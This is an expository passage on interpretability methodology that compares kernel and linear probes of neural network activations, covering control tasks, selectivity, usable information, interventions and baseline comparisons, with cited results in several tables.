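Even when a kernel matrix has full rank, some labels are harder to fit than others. With σ² = 20, the product label on the four points has an eigenvalue of 0.009, so fitting it takes weights about 110 times as large as the labels. *On the numerical rank of radial basis function kernels in high dimension* (2017) shows that low-rank kernels can approximate RBF kernels closely. In practice, a penalty or rounding error can therefore stop a probe from fitting some labels.

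Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, counted how many passes through the data a kernel classifier needed to reach zero training error. They compared the RBF kernel with the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which falls off more sharply near zero distance:

| Dataset | RBF, true labels | RBF, random labels | Laplacian, true labels | Laplacian, random labels |
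|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20 | 873 | 4 | 7 |
| House numbers | 46 | 1,066 | 8 | 21 |
| Speech sounds | 7 | 22 | 3 | 4 |

Stopping training early would make the RBF kernel look much less able to memorise than it is. Belkin and colleagues found that kernel classifiers that fit their training data perfectly were close to optimal on new data, even after they had randomised some of the training labels. Training accuracy therefore does not show whether a kernel probe has found a real property.

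### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) test memorisation by giving each distinct word a random label and keeping it wherever the word occurs. "Love" might always be a "number", for example. A probe can label the word in new sentences only if it recognises the word and has memorised its label. If each occurrence had its own random label, every probe should score at chance on new data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

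They tested probes for 45 part-of-speech tags on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorisation. An RBF probe would probably have low selectivity too, since occurrences of one word tend to lie close together and the probe can learn a separate label for each cluster.

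In the task that labels word pairs, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and a bilinear probe 89.0%, but the network also scored higher on the control task, with 93.0% against 82.4%. After Hewitt and Liang tuned each probe for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe by 92.8% to 91.0%. They conclude that a bilinear function can't extract all of ELMo's information about syntax.

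Selectivity can also distinguish networks on which probes reach similar accuracy. Linear probes reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network apparently relied more on word identity.

A probe on an untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity can't establish what training contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which is reasonable if "encodes" includes information carried over from the input.

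Random labels should preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help when copied into another run. Earlier activations helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

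### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity. If H_q(T | R) is a probe's average log loss when it predicts the property T from the representation R, then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so they advise using the best one available. They also point out that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising words, because it is part of knowing a language.

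They prefer to compare the network with a baseline that uses only the word itself. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Probes on multilingual BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and probes on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations it did better in all eleven, but the largest gain was 12% of the initial uncertainty.

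The true gains cannot be negative, since BERT's activations identify the word, but some of the estimates were negative because the probes had too little data to extract all the information. As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, even an attempt to measure total information therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

Later work found another weakness in control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads properties out of a language model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)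 avoids control tasks by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or complicated weights then gets a worse score even if its final accuracy is high.

### Usable information

The dispute is easier to settle once a researcher states which probes are allowed. Usable information does this by fixing the family V of allowed predictors. If the four points are equally common, the product label has 1 bit of entropy, and the usable information is:

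| Representation | Linear predictors | RBF predictors |
|---|---|---|
| The four points | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A wide random ReLU layer applied to them | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The random layer raises the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit without any training. The contribution of training is therefore better measured by

I_V(trained activations → Y) − I_V(untrained activations → Y),

with the same V for both terms.

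For an RBF probe, the family V should specify the kernel's width and a limit on the size of the weights. Without that limit, V can fit any labels in a finite sample, so all of the label's entropy would appear usable on the training data. Even with the limit, the estimate of usable information has to come from held-out data.

### Decoding a property and using it

Even when a layer contains usable information about a property, the network may not use it. Suppose a layer stores x₁ and x₂, but every later weight on x₂ is zero. A probe can read x₂ perfectly, but changing x₂ can't affect the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four basic ways interpretability research goes wrong, one of which is reporting that a network computes a concept because the concept can be decoded from it.

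This mistake is especially easy to make with kernel probes because they do some of the computation themselves. An RBF probe can read the product x₁x₂ from the layer above even if no later neuron combines the two coordinates.

The natural test is to change the property inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly. With a linear probe, adding cw to any activation raises its score by c‖w‖², so a single direction works everywhere. For an RBF probe with the score Σ αⱼk(hⱼ, h), the direction of steepest increase is

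Σ αⱼk(hⱼ, h)(hⱼ − h)/σ²,

which depends on the activation h.

Following this direction can fail even in the four-point example. With the labels as weights, the steepest way down from P = (1, 1), which has label 1, leads straight to (0, 0), where the score and its slope are both 0. Continuing in a straight line raises the score again and ends at S = (−1, −1), whose label is also 1. The score never becomes negative, so the intervention never changes the label. A small sideways push would eventually lead to Q or R, depending on the push.

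Deleting a direction in the kernel's feature space isn't a reliable alternative, because there may be no activation with the resulting features. This problem also affected the attempt to erase gender from word vectors.

Replacing one real activation with another avoids both problems. For the four points, the effect on the output depends on what the later layers use:

| Replacement for P | They use x₁x₂ | They use only x₁ | They use only x₂ |
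|---|---|---|---|
| Q = (1, −1) | output changes | no change | output changes |
| R = (−1, 1) | output changes | output changes | no change |
| S = (−1, −1) | no change | output changes | output changes |

No single replacement identifies the product, because flipping it always flips x₁ or x₂ as well, so the researcher needs the whole pattern. In a language model, two activations also differ in thousands of other ways, so the replacement should change only the few directions on which the kernel probe depends. Engels and colleagues could do this for weekdays because they had already found the plane containing the circle. An ordinary RBF probe uses distances in all directions and doesn't supply such a plane.

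If an intervention doesn't change the output, the network may still use the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of two neurons, A and B, that both copy an input X, with an output of 1 if either neuron is 1. When X is 1, setting A to 0 doesn't change the output because B is still 1. The researcher would have to set both neurons to 0 to change it.

### Comparisons for a kernel probe

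Before attempting an intervention, a researcher can rule out simpler explanations by running a linear probe on the same activations and tuning its penalty as carefully as the kernel probe's width and penalty. Anyone who claims that the encoding is nonlinear has to explain the difference in performance between the two probes.

Both probes should also run on the raw input, which for a language model usually means the token embeddings. *Character Information in Language Models* found that facts about a word's spelling could largely be read from its token embedding, and recommends reporting that baseline. If the kernel probe beats the linear one by as much on the embeddings as on later layers, those layers didn't create the nonlinear code.

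Running the same probes on randomly initialized, untrained copies of a network shows whether random layers would also produce the gap between RBF and linear probes. If the RBF probe leads by 5 points on both the trained network and the copies, the lead is no evidence of learned nonlinear structure. The kernel's width needs separate tuning for each network, because typical distances between activations will differ. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

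Probes trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on held-out data. If they score higher, the test data probably overlap with the training data. However, shuffled labels can't replace the untrained network as a control. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes with shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on the number comparisons, while probes on the untrained model scored up to 0.89. A control task with one random label per word would show how much the kernel probe can gain by memorising words.

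Test data should differ from the training data in whatever the probe could have memorised. *Learning to Read Out* kept each pair of numbers in either the training or the test set, but individual numbers appeared in both, so a probe could learn their values one at a time. Putting each number in only one set would have prevented this. A dataset from another source is an even harder test, and the researcher should fix the kernel, its width and the penalty before looking at that data.
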